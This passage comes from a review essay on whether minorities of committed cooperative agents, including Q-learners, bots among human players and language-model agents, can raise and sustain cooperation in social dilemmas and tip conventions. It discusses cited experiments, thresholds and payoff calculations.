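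The article identifies the Q-learners, rather than the tit-for-tat players, as the catalyst for cooperation. A grid made up entirely of tit-for-tat players stays near its initial level of cooperation, here 50%, because they only copy the moves they see. Adding a few Q-learners brings the grid to almost full cooperation, because the Q-learners discover that cooperating earns higher rewards and the tit-for-tat players copy them.

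*Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports a similar division of labour with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of scores. In a network of ten agents, a single learner quickly learned to cooperate when the others followed a fixed reputation-based version of tit-for-tat. In another test, the learner joined a group that would otherwise have settled on defection. The learner started the shift to cooperation by learning to cooperate first, which improved reputations and led the others to cooperate with it and then among themselves.

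### Seeding a population that uses reputations

In a large population, partners may never meet again, so they can't retaliate directly. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) studied ten Q-learners who met at random and saw whether each other's reputation was good or bad. Cooperating reduced an agent's payoff by c = 1 and gave its partner b = 5. After every encounter, a central authority gave each agent a good reputation if it had cooperated with a good partner or defected against a bad one, and a bad reputation otherwise.

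With this rule, a model based on imitation predicts about 70% cooperation, but the Q-learners did no better than under a rule that gave everyone a bad reputation. Even when b was 10, their cooperation reached only 40%. Universal defection is still stable under a good reputation rule, because agents gain nothing from a good reputation if nobody rewards it.

Cooperation can emerge more easily under reward learning than under imitation. In *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024), cooperation appeared once contributions were multiplied by about 3.3 under Q-learning, compared with a little under 4.6 under imitation. That experiment had no committed agents, but it means that applying results from one kind of learning to the other can either overestimate or underestimate cooperation.

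Anastassacos and colleagues then replaced some of the learners with committed agents that cooperated only with partners in good standing. Cooperation rose sharply when these agents made up 20% of the population, and the same proportion had the same effect in populations of other sizes. The remaining learners adopted the committed agents' rule rather than cooperating unconditionally, because helping a partner with a bad reputation would have damaged their own.

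The 20% matches the value calculated from the payoffs. If a learner meets a good partner while all the other learners defect, cooperating loses it 1 now. It also gives the learner a good reputation at its next encounter, which earns it 5 if the next partner is a committed agent. The expected gain therefore exceeds the loss once committed agents make up more than c/b, or 20%, of its partners. The expected gain is 0.56 with one committed agent among the other nine and 1.11 with two.

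This is the same threshold as for discriminatory agents among imitators, because conditional cooperators raise the payoff from cooperating itself. The threshold varies with the payoffs, but Anastassacos and colleagues ran their seeding experiments only at b = 5.

They also tried adding a self-play reward, a bonus based on how well an agent's policy would do against a copy of itself. An agent that cooperates with its copy earns 4, and one that defects earns nothing, so the bonus favours cooperation even without committed partners. By itself, it raised cooperation to at most 75%. Some learners cooperated only with good partners and others only with bad ones, and the two groups kept failing to help each other. Committed agents settled which label to reward, and 5% of them was then enough for at least 90% cooperation. (Five per cent of ten agents is half an agent, so this result must come from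 a larger population.)

The article is inconsistent about the strength of the bonus. Its formula gives the self-play reward a weight of 40% in this setting, but its discussion of the results implies 60%. A more serious limitation is that the bonus requires changing how the ordinary agents learn, which a firm can do to its own agents but not to a rival's. The 20% figure is therefore the relevant one for shared deployments.

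Both figures depend on the central authority. When a randomly chosen agent judged each encounter instead, the learners also had to learn how to assign reputations, and they received no reward for doing it well. Seeding half the population produced only 30% cooperation among the learners. Adding the self-play reward raised this to 80%, and the learners usually agreed on a simpler rule in which cooperators are good and defectors are bad.

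A committed group that makes up half the population is no longer a minority. The likely problem is that untrained judges assign labels almost at random, so a conditional cooperator can't tell whom to reward. In the model of discriminatory agents, no share of these agents was enough to stabilise cooperation once recognition was no better than chance. A platform that keeps reliable records may therefore do more for cooperation than a firm that adds more committed agents.

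### Steering agents under uncertain incentives

Agents in a shared deployment may not know which game they are playing. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) paired agents from a pool of ten in a two-player public goods game. Each agent had four coins, and a factor f multiplied whatever the pair contributed before they split it. At f = 0.5, both agents end up worse off if both contribute. At f = 1.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and at f = 3.5, contributing is best whatever the partner does. Committed "steering agents" contributed only if f appeared to be at least 1 and their partner had a good reputation.

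When agents observed f accurately, steering agents made no significant difference. Q-learners with a reputation system already cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma without them. In the previous experiment, cooperation failed almost completely, even though the incentives were stronger than here, where b was only three times c. Orzan and colleagues point to the smaller gap between the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection, but repeated play seems a more likely reason. Each pair played 200 rounds in a row, so an agent that spoiled its reputation immediately faced the consequences from the same partner.

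They then added a large random error to each agent's observation of f. The learners in this test used neural networks, and without a reputation system their cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 78% to 16%. The table shows the results with reputations and different shares of steering agents.

| Steering agents | Contributing is harmful (f = 0.5) | Prisoner's dilemma (f = 1.5) | Contributing is always best (f = 3.5) |
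|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 22% | 33% | 65% |
| 30% | 29% | 41% | 55% |
| 50% | 34% | 64% | 83% |
| 70% | 37% | 76% | 87% |
| 90% | 45% | 98% | 100% |

A minority of steering agents added little to the cooperation that reputation had already produced. When they made up 30% of the pool, cooperation rose by 8 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and fell by 10 points in the game where cooperating was always best. Neither change would pass the strict significance test that Orzan and colleagues used. The large gains came when steering agents made up at least half the pool. Steering agents also raised cooperation at f = 0.5, where cooperating made both players worse off, so an agent committed to cooperating can mislead others when it misreads the situation.

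It is unclear whether these averages include the steering agents. If they do, the 98% figure is hard to explain. With the stated error, a steering agent would see a value of at least 1 only 60% of the time when f is 1.5, so a pool with 90% steering agents could reach at most 64%. The averages may cover only the learners, or the steering agents may have seen more accurate values than the article describes.

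### Learners that recognise committed agents

In most of these experiments, the learners can't treat committed agents differently from everyone else, which favours the committed minority. On the grid, a Q-learner has to make the same move against all its neighbours. In the repeated game with 20-round matches, a learner sees recent moves but not its partner's identity, so whatever it learns from tit-for-tat partners carries over to other learners.

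Learners that can tell committed agents from other learners may cooperate with the committed agents but keep defecting against one another. Anastassacos and Musolesi also tested learners that predict a partner's next move. These learned to defect against each other even with tit-for-tat agents in the group.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) gives stronger evidence. In its experiments, deep reinforcement learning agents trained in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a mixture of other learners and fixed opponents came to cooperate. The agents collapsed into mutual defection when the experimenters told each agent at the start of an episode which opponent it faced, and also when training included no fixed opponents.

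The fixed opponents in this experiment followed random policies, so they provided variety rather than an example of cooperation. An agent that meets many unfamiliar opponents learns to work out during an episode how its current partner behaves, and to adapt. That makes the agent open to extortion, because a partner can shape its behaviour by rewarding some moves and not others. When two agents that had learned to extort met, each pushed the other towards cooperation. A committed minority might therefore help learners cooperate without being cooperative itself, as long as the learners have to discover whom they are facing.

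This is a problem for operators who want to label their committed agents. In the model of Samaritan agents, being able to recognise the AI agents helped when imitators disregarded payoffs. Agents that learn from their own rewards, however, could use the label to cooperate only with the committed agents, or to exploit them if they cooperate unconditionally.

In more realistic environments, agents still have an incentive to exploit cooperators. *SocialJax* (2025), a set of test environments for deep reinforcement learning, includes a game in which agents must clean a polluted river before apples will grow. At least three agents have to clean, while the others can collect apples. In a mining game, cooperators tend to leave the iron ore alone, so a defector can collect more of it. *SocialJax* measured these incentives by mixing agents trained to cooperate with agents trained to act selfishly,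 and found that in several games, once enough agents cooperate, another agent earns more by defecting. A learner that joins a group of committed cleaners would therefore have a reason to leave the cleaning to them.

Learners may still cooperate in such settings if their actions have lasting consequences. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions under which self-interested reinforcement learners cooperate because they value the future more than a short-term temptation. Committed agents can create lasting consequences by responding to defection, but a resource that visibly deteriorates can also create them without any committed agents.

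### Paying learners instead

An operator whose own agents can't make cooperation the more rewarding choice through their behaviour could pay the other agents directly. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator that watches a repeated game and adds payments to the players' rewards. In the stag hunt with T = 0.5 and S = −0.5, the mediator could promise players 0.5 whenever they cooperate and their partner defects, plus a small bonus every time they cooperate. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the partner does, and once everyone cooperates, the mediator pays only the bonus.

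Zhang and colleagues proved that payments of this kind can steer any no-regret learners to a chosen pure equilibrium in games like this one, and that the average payment per round can shrink towards zero. In the stag hunt, the promise works like insurance. A committed minority can provide that insurance only if it makes up more than half of a learner's partners. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5, mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium, so the mediator would have to pay each cooperator at least 0.5 per round indefinitely.

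Payments also require less knowledge of the other agents. An operator that acts only through its own moves must know the learners' payoffs to choose a policy that makes cooperation their best response. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) cites results showing that a player generally can't discover these payoffs through its own moves without further assumptions or details of the learners' algorithms. It can discover them if it can also pay the learners. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) also treats steering without knowledge of the learner's payoffs as a separate and harder problem. In practice, though, only a platform or a firm with an agreed payment channel could reward a rival's agents.

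### After the committed agents leave

None of the Q-learning experiments removed the committed agents to see whether cooperation lasted. The closest result is theoretical. *Circumventing the Price of Anarchy* (Balcan, Blum and Mansour, 2013) analyses a public campaign that persuades a random fraction of players to follow good advice for a while. The other players settle on their best responses. Then the campaign ends, and all players, including those who followed the advice, can switch to whatever is best for them.

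In some games, a very small fraction of committed agents is enough for lasting improvement. Balcan and colleagues give the example of travellers who share the price of a van. Suppose ten people are splitting an expensive van that costs 8, while an equally good one costs 1. Each pays 0.80, and anyone who switched alone would pay 1, so nobody does. If one person commits to the cheap van, the next to join pays 0.50, and soon everyone moves. Each then pays 0.10, so nobody goes back when the commitment ends.

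In games where players want to match their neighbours, the campaign had to reach more than half of the agents, at least when everyone had enough neighbours, which agrees with the stag hunt calculation. In some job-scheduling games, even reaching almost every agent did not guarantee a good result. *Near Optimality in Covering and Packing Games* (2011) extended the approach to another class of games and found that a campaign needs to reach only a small constant fraction of agents.

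The improvement lasts in these games because the better state is an equilibrium, unlike mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation in the reputation experiment should last too. Once all the learners reward good reputations, an agent that defects against a good partner saves 1 but forgoes 5 at its next encounter, even if no committed agents remain. A simple test would be to remove the committed agents after training.

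Even where cooperation is an equilibrium, committed agents are not guaranteed to stabilise it among every kind of learner. Zhang and colleagues proved that no fixed total budget for payments is always enough to steer no-regret learners. In their counterexample, the players return to the worse equilibrium when the payments stop, and they have little regret because each is responding well to the other. The same could happen after committed agents leave a stag hunt, since mutual defection is an equilibrium there too. Later arrivals can also overturn an established convention. *Hierarchical Heuristic Learning towards Efficient Norm Emergence* describes a study in which a small number of fixed-strategy agents joined a population that had settled on a norm and converted it to another.

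A removal test would also have to run long enough. Some no-regret learners rank actions by their total payoffs so far, and *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* shows that an opponent can exploit them by behaving one way for half the game and then switching. Suppose such a learner plays 1,000 rounds of the stag hunt with cooperative partners, who then all start defecting. Cooperation has a lead of 500 points by then, and the lead shrinks by only 0.5 per round, so the learner keeps cooperating for roughly another 1,000 rounds. An operator who withdrew the committed agents and checked a few hundred rounds later could mistake this delay for stable cooperation.

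## Experiments with people and cooperative bots

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, agents that learn from their own rewards come to exploit a partner who always cooperates, and agents that copy high earners end up copying the exploiters. People are less predictable. Shen, He and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond a binary theorizing of prosociality* that students cooperated more than twice as often when every partner was a bot that always cooperated. Nobody had told these students that their partners were bots. When only a quarter of partners were bots, students cooperated no more with one another than an earlier group had without any bots.

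### When every partner always cooperates

Shen and colleagues recruited 964 undergraduates in Kunming, China. In each round, a student met an anonymous partner they would never meet again, so nobody could retaliate or build a reputation. Two cooperators earned 2 each, and two defectors earned nothing. If only one student defected, the defector earned 4 and the cooperator lost 2. Defecting therefore earned a student 2 more whatever the partner did.

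In the main experiment, 122 students played blocks of 15 rounds under three conditions. They played with one another, with bots that always cooperated, or with the same bots plus an on-screen message that this player always cooperated. The message didn't identify the player as a bot. A separate group of 120 students was told on screen that their partner was a bot that always cooperated and couldn't receive any money.

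| Partners | What students knew | Cooperation overall | Cooperation in a student's first block |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Other students | Nothing | 14.3% | 21% |
| Committed bots | Nothing | 31.3% | 39% |
| Committed bots | The partner always cooperates | 32.8% | 32% |
| Committed bots | The partner is a bot, always cooperates and earns nothing | 17.3% | 17.3% |

The last column is the fairer comparison for the separate group because that group played only one block, while the others played six and became less cooperative over time in some conditions. It covers only about 40 students in each of the first three rows. In that column, students who knew that they faced a bot cooperated slightly less than students who faced one another.

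Without bots, cooperation fell from 27% in the first round of a block to 10% in the last. With undisclosed bots, it rose from 22% to 31%. Students who imitated high earners or learned from their own rewards would not be expected to cooperate more, because the results screen showed them in every round how much more they earned by defecting. Reciprocity is a likelier explanation. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with a smaller benefit from mutual cooperation. Cooperation was 8.4% without bots, 24.2% with undisclosed bots and 11% with bots that students knew to be bots.

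### Who cooperated and who exploited the bots

After the game, Shen and colleagues measured how each student divided money between themselves and someone else. About half the students in the main experiment were "prosocial", meaning they gave weight to the other person's share. These students raised their cooperation from 19% to 45% when they met undisclosed bots, and accounted for most of the overall increase. "Individualistic" students, who mainly maximised their own share, increased their cooperation from 8% to 17%. The six "competitive" students showed no clear change.

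Even the prosocial students defected more than half the time against partners who never defected. The typical individualistic student earned 3.93 out of 4 per round, equivalent to cooperating once in 30 rounds. This group's 17% average cooperation rate therefore comes from a few people who cooperated a lot.

Under the same payoff rules, a committed partner loses 0.75 per round when students cooperate 31% of the time, and breaks even only at 50%. Students who played one another earned about 0.29. An operator whose agents played this policy would therefore bear these losses while other people received most of the benefit from the increased cooperation.

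Prosocial students cooperated only 28% of the time when they knew they were facing bots. That figure isn't quite comparable with the 45%, because the bot group answered the money-dividing questions about a bot that couldn't keep the money. As a result, some students who are generous to people were probably classified as individualistic.

### When only some partners are committed

In the main experiment, every student's only partners were bots, so the bots weren't a minority. Shen and colleagues then ran four more experiments, with 120 students each, in which a student met a committed partner with a fixed probability and another student otherwise. Every student played one block without labels and one in which the screen identified the committed partners, though not as bots. The table also includes the first group of students' results without bots and with bots only.

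| Chance of meeting a committed partner | Cooperation without labels | Cooperation with labelled committed partners | Cooperation with other students when committed partners had labels |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 14.3% | – | – |
| 25% | 11.0% | 27.6% | 13.3% |
| 35% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 17.3% | 24.0% | 17.2% |
| 75% | 20.7% | 25.2% | 19.1% |
| 100% | 31.3% | 32.8% | – |

Shen and colleagues conclude that a minority of committed cooperators can increase cooperation, especially when people can identify them. With committed partners labelled, cooperation was higher than the 14.3% baseline even when they made up only a quarter of all partners. But nearly all of the increase was in cooperation towards the committed partners. Cooperation towards other students was 13.3%, slightly below the baseline. A labelled minority of 25% therefore did not stabilise cooperation in the stricter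 sense of getting ordinary agents to cooperate with one another.

The labels make this kind of discrimination easy, as they would for the learners that recognise their partners. Without labels, students couldn't single out the committed partners, but cooperation with a committed minority of 25% was still significantly lower than the baseline. The minority may not have caused this drop, because the baseline came from different students, who played three times as many rounds. The regression also counts 14,520 decisions as separate observations, even though each student made many of them, so it probably overstates how certain the small differences are.

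There is also no sign of a critical mass in the unlabelled results. Between 25% and 75%, cooperation rises by about two percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of committed partners. The jump between 75% and 100% could reflect a threshold, but it could also reflect differences between the groups of students being compared.

### When the bots leave

Unlike the studies of Q-learners, the main experiment tested whether cooperation survives the removal of the committed agents. Four times, students went directly from a block with bots to a block with one another, without an announcement. In three of these switches, average cooperation per block, estimated from the published trend lines, fell from 36% to 14%, from 31% to 10% and from 32% to 14%. In the fourth, it fell only from 28.5% to 24.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

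Bots could also restart cooperation. In one session, students cooperated about 3% of the time in their second consecutive block without bots, and about 25% of the time in the next block, which had labelled bots. So people respond quickly to committed partners, but in three cases out of four the response soon faded, as one would expect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

### One bot in a group of four

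*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) tested a committed agent in a setting closer to a shared deployment. Three people and a bot played ten rounds of a public goods game. Each received 100 tokens per round and chose how many to contribute. Contributions were multiplied by 1.5 and split equally among the four players, so a contributor got back 0.375 tokens for each token contributed. The bot contributed everything, contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. Half the groups believed the fourth member was a person, and the other half knew it was an AI.

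The bot's strategy and label made little difference to contributions. In every condition, the 236 participants contributed roughly 40 to 50 tokens at the start and 30 to 40 at the end, so the unconditional cooperator didn't stop the usual decline. Groups with that bot tended to contribute slightly more, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Groups with the free-riding bot contributed slightly more than groups with the conditional bot.

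This result agrees with the Kunming experiment when a similar share of partners is committed, though the two studies seem to conflict overall. In Mutzner and colleagues' groups, the bot was one of each person's three partners. The closest Kunming condition is the 35% one, where undisclosed bots also had no significant effect.

The size of people's responses is also similar. In the main Kunming experiment, partners' cooperation rose from 14% to 100% and the students' own cooperation rose by 17 points, a fifth as much. Mutzner and colleagues found that people contributed 0.14 tokens more for each extra token the others had contributed on average in the previous round. Replacing a free-riding bot with an unconditional cooperator raises the average contribution of a person's three partners by 33 tokens. The person should then contribute about 5 tokens more in the next round, and about 7 more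 once habit and the other two people's responses take effect.

The experiment could easily have missed an effect that small. Participants' average contributions had a standard deviation of about 21 tokens, and each strategy had about 79 participants, so the difference between two strategies has a margin of error of more than 6 tokens. The real margin is wider, because people in the same group influence one another and there were only about 26 groups per strategy.

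The regression that found no significant effect of strategy also holds the others' previous contributions constant. If those include the bot's contribution, as they seem to, the regression controls for the main way the bot could influence anyone. Its result would then mean only that the bot's strategy had no significant effect beyond that of the bot's contributions to the total.

Another explanation, from Mutzner and colleagues, is that participants saw only the group total and couldn't tell what the bot was doing. That probably weakened the bot's influence as an example. But the students in Kunming saw each partner's choice, and a minority of unlabelled bots still didn't influence them. Showing individual contributions might not be enough unless people can also see that the same member contributes every time.

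### Committed people

Some people behave much like committed agents without being instructed to. Weber and Murnighan (2008), in *Suckers or Saviors? Consistent Contributors in Social Dilemmas*, described four studies of people who contribute in every round whatever the others do. Groups that included such a person contributed more, and the consistent contributors were generally no worse off and sometimes better off. Weber and Murnighan attribute this to what the other members infer about the group's norms.

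This result is more favourable than that of either bot experiment. It fits the idea that others need to be able to recognise a committed member over time. People learn little about what a group expects from a stranger who cooperates once, and little about any individual member if they see only the group's total contribution. But a person who contributes consistently may differ from a bot in other ways, and people may also find it easier to keep contributing when they join a group that is already cooperative.

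Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, followed 94 people over 20 weekdays as they each played up to 400 ten-round games. Defecting is safest in the last round, because the partner can't respond. Players who expect this defect in the ninth round, then in the eighth, and so on, until cooperation unravels. During the first week, the first defection came earlier and earlier, but then its timing stopped changing. About 40% of the players were "resilient cooperators", who didn't join in the unravelling even though they lost a good deal by holding out.

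Such players give others a reason to delay defecting. Suppose T = 1.5 and everyone else plans to defect first in round ten. A player who defects in round nine instead gains 0.5 against these partners. Against a resilient partner who retaliates, the same player loses 1, because they give up a round of mutual cooperation and can no longer exploit that partner in the last round. Waiting until round ten is therefore better if more than a third of partners are resilient.

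Using a learning model, Mao and colleagues predicted that a large enough minority of resilient cooperators could permanently stop cooperation from unravelling. This remains a prediction because they observed which players were resilient rather than assigning anyone to the role. The mechanism also depends on partners meeting repeatedly, which the design of the Kunming experiment prevented. The 40% minority is also much larger than the few volunteers in the evacuation model.

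### How people treat cooperative machines

If a bot can't pass as a person, people may exploit it more readily. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Algorithm exploitation*, using nine experiments with American participants who always knew whether they faced a person or an AI agent. The AI agents cooperated as often as people did in the same game, so they weren't committed cooperators. The table gives the share of participants who cooperated.

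| Game | With a person | With an AI agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken (the snowdrift game) | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity game, last move | 43% | 22% |

In the trust game, the first player takes a risk by cooperating, and the second then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for their partner. The reciprocity game is similar, except that the partner gains nothing by cooperating, so their cooperative move can't be selfish. In both games, participants made the choice in the table knowing that their partner had already cooperated.

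Participants expected AI agents to cooperate about as often as people, so distrust doesn't explain the difference. They were more willing to take advantage of AI agents, and those who exploited one in the reciprocity game felt less guilty than those who exploited a person. In the stag hunt, where exploiting a cooperative partner leaves the exploiter worse off, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. The stag hunt is therefore the safest of these games for a committed AI agent, whether its partners are people or payoff-driven agents.

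A later study suggests that this reaction isn't universal. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, ran the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. In the prisoner's dilemma, participants cooperated about equally often with people and AI agents, 41% and 42% of the time. As second players in the trust game, 66% cooperated with a person and 56% with an AI agent. That gap could be due to chance, but the data don't rule out a modest amount of exploitation. People in Japan who exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States.

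Who receives the machine's earnings also matters. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*, people who could share money with a machine offered almost twice as much when they knew a person would receive it as when they had no information. The published experiment, *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, had 1,198 participants. The Kunming students learned both that their partner was a bot and that it couldn't receive money, so either fact could explain why they cooperated so little.

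A company's agent earns money for someone, but people may not have much sympathy for a company. In follow-up trust game experiments, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI agent was earning money for an institution, and these participants still exploited it.

### Bots that talk or retaliate

Unconditional cooperation may be the wrong policy for an agent that people know is a machine. In *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) let people chat with a language model before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each of the eight conditions had 144 participants. One model was prompted to help its partner, another to care only about itself, and a third to be fair while giving its own interests slightly more weight.

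The helpful model almost always cooperated, yet people cooperated with it significantly less than with other people. They cooperated with the fair model about as much as with people, even though it sometimes broke its promises. Among participants who had met the helpful model, some expected others to exploit it and some expected them to reciprocate. They also thought it less intelligent than a person. The results were similar when the label didn't specify whether the partner was a machine, so the label alone can't explain why the helpful model did worse.

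A model that retaliates can do much better in repeated games. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played prisoner's dilemmas in which each round had an 80% chance of leading to another. Most played against GPT-5.2 and knew it. Those people cooperated 49% of the time without communication and 84% when they could chat once before each game. Chatting before every round raised this only to 85%, about 8 points higher than when two people played each other with the same chance to chat.

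GPT-5.2 received no fixed rule, but tit-for-tat described its behaviour best. It opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first. Its retaliation gave people a reason to cooperate. The payoffs were 30 for mutual cooperation, 37 for a lone defector and 17 for mutual defection. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates therefore earns 150 in a game of average length, whereas one who always defects earns 105. In Kunming, by contrast, a student always earned more by defecting.

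Even so, half the choices without chat were defections, so retaliation alone wasn't enough. A single conversation probably helped people work out what the model would do. Anwar and Georgalos didn't have pairs of people play without chat, so their experiment can't show whether people would have penalised the machine in that case. It also paired each person with one AI partner, so it didn't test whether a few such agents would make people cooperate with one another.

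### If agents have to be disclosed

Rules may prevent operators from passing their agents off as people. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Karpus and colleagues describe earlier research in which learning algorithms got people to cooperate as long as the algorithms seemed human, but cooperation collapsed once people knew they were not.

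If every committed agent had to work in the same way as the undisclosed bots in Kunming, such a rule would remove most of the benefit. But the experiments suggest that the effect of disclosure depends on the setting:

- In the one-shot games, Americans cooperated less with a known AI agent when they could gain by exploiting it. People in Japan showed no clear difference.
- In Mutzner and colleagues' groups, the AI label changed average contributions by less than 5 tokens out of 100. The bot's influence was already so weak, however, that there was little for the label to remove.
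- With GPT-5.2, people who could chat cooperated at least as much as they did with a person.

*When Trust Collides* (2025) found that a partner's declared identity affected cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but that the effect depended on the player's gender.

A platform can partly offset people's lower cooperation with machines by changing the incentives. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, studied people who believed that all their partners were machines. Mutzner and colleagues report that punishment alone raised cooperation, but not to the level seen with human partners, and that punishment and rewards together closed the gap. They suspect that the human majority in their own groups also helped protect cooperation, an effect that could weaken as the share of AI agents grows.

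Disclosing an agent's policy is different from disclosing that it is a machine. In Kunming, students who knew that a partner would always cooperate treated that partner better when committed partners were a minority, but didn't treat anyone else better. Announcing a conditional policy could do more, because people would then know what they stand to lose by defecting. An operator could announce both the policy and the fact that the agent is a machine.

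## Experiments with populations of language models

A language-model agent responds to a prompt that describes the game and its history, so the thresholds found for agents that learn by imitation or from rewards may not apply to it. In a population of such agents, a committed minority could change a convention, where every agent gains by matching the others, or sustain costly cooperation, where each agent gains by leaving the effort to others. Researchers know much more about conventions, which are also the easier case.

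### Changing a convention

In the naming game, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name without seeing the other's choice, and both score if the names match. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* with groups of agents that all used the same language model. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Agents saw their own last few interactions in the prompt but weren't told that they belonged to a population. With 24 agents and ten possible names, groups using three of the four models still settled on a shared name within about 15 rounds.

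Ashery and colleagues then started populations in full agreement on one of two names and introduced committed agents that always used the other. Above a critical mass of committed agents, the whole population switched. The critical mass ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B, which was a single agent in a population of 48, to 67% for Llama 2 70B, which is a majority. In laboratory experiments with people, it was about 25%.

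The critical mass depended on the model and on which name the population had agreed on. Even models with no initial preference developed one as they played, and it took fewer committed agents to overturn agreement on the less favoured name. In Llama 3.1 populations, agreement on that name collapsed even when there were no committed agents.

An agent that knew exactly how many others used each name would switch only once more than half of them had switched. When agents have short memories, a smaller group can succeed. In a simplified model, each agent uses whichever name most of its last five partners used. In a large population, some agents will meet three committed partners in five by chance and switch, which makes others more likely to switch too. The critical mass needed to keep this process from stalling is about 17%, or 11% if agents remember only three partners. In the tipping tests,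 Llama 3 had a memory of three and the other models had five, so the 2% figure is probably partly due to the set-up.

Critics objected that models might just be reproducing what they had read about such games in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) cites the tipping points and collective preferences as evidence of real group dynamics. The objection matters less for an operator, who needs to know whether agents will switch, whatever the reason. But it is a reason not to assume that the same thresholds hold for conventions that models have never read about.

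### Where the committed agents sit

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) extended the naming game to networks. Its agents followed policies that an earlier study had extracted from four language models. For every possible memory of five interactions, that study recorded how likely each model was to choose each of two words. A program can draw an agent's moves from these probabilities without calling the model, so the tipping tests could use 10,000 agents. Passaro and colleagues defined the threshold as the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the convention in at least half the runs.

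On the most uneven network, about half the agents had four or five neighbours, while the best-connected 2.5% had between 36 and 100. The median threshold was 3% when the committed agents were placed at these hubs, 16% when placed at random and 35% when placed at the least connected points.

The three figures are nearly equal when measured as shares of encounters instead of shares of agents. The hubs have about 55 neighbours each, against an average of 8.6, so the most connected 3% or so of agents account for about 16% of all link ends. The least connected 35% mostly have four neighbours each and account for about 17%. The convention therefore tips when roughly one encounter in six is with a committed agent, wherever the committed agents sit in the network. For an operator, the share of other agents' interactions that its agents take part in is a better guide to whether they can tip a convention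 than the number of agents it runs.

The medians are taken across very different models and words. The next table gives the share of committed agents needed under random placement, first when every agent can meet every other and then when each has only four neighbours.

| Model | Favoured word, everyone connected | Favoured word, four neighbours | Less favoured word, everyone connected | Less favoured word, four neighbours |
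|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |

Here "favoured" describes the established word that the committed agents are trying to replace. An operator who wants agents to adopt a new format for job logs, say, should first find out which format the models drift towards by themselves. If they already lean towards the new one, a handful of committed agents may be enough. (The same goes for anyone with a harmful convention to spread.)

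We can't tell from these results whether the agents would give anything up for one another, because an agent that adopts the committed agents' word stops losing 50 points each time it meets one of them.

### Committed contributors in a public goods game

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of committed cooperators among language models. Groups of ten agents played ten rounds of a public goods game. Each agent started with 10 tokens and decided what share of its current wealth to contribute. The program tripled the total and split it equally among the ten agents, so a contributor immediately got back 0.3 of each token it put in. Each group contained zero, one or two committed agents that always contributed everything. The rest ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3.

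Without committed agents, contributions typically started at about 55% and declined. With DeepSeek, Hu and colleagues' baseline model, contributions fell by 3.1 percentage points per round. One committed agent almost stopped the decline, and two made contributions rise by 1.2 points per round. These figures exclude the committed agents' own contributions, so a minority of 10% to 20% changed how ordinary agents behaved. The effect was much stronger than in the groups of three people and one bot, where an unconditional cooperator didn't stop the decline.

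Showing every agent's individual contribution, instead of only the group average, slowed the decline by about as much as adding one committed agent. A platform that can publish this information might get the same benefit without asking any operator to make a sacrifice.

However, the game is a weaker test of costly cooperation than it looks, because wealth carries over from round to round. Suppose the other nine agents always contribute 55% of what they have. If an agent contributes a token in round eight, the others become richer and put part of that wealth back into the pool. By the end of round ten, the agent has received 1.61 tokens in return. A purely selfish agent would therefore gain by contributing in the first eight rounds, and contributing is a sacrifice only in the last two. In a shared deployment where credits reset each day, restraint would not bring a comparable return.

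The compounding also helps the committed agents. If the ordinary agents contribute 55% throughout, each of two committed agents ends with about a fifth less than an ordinary agent in the same group, but roughly seven times as much as an agent in a group where contributions decline at DeepSeek's rate.

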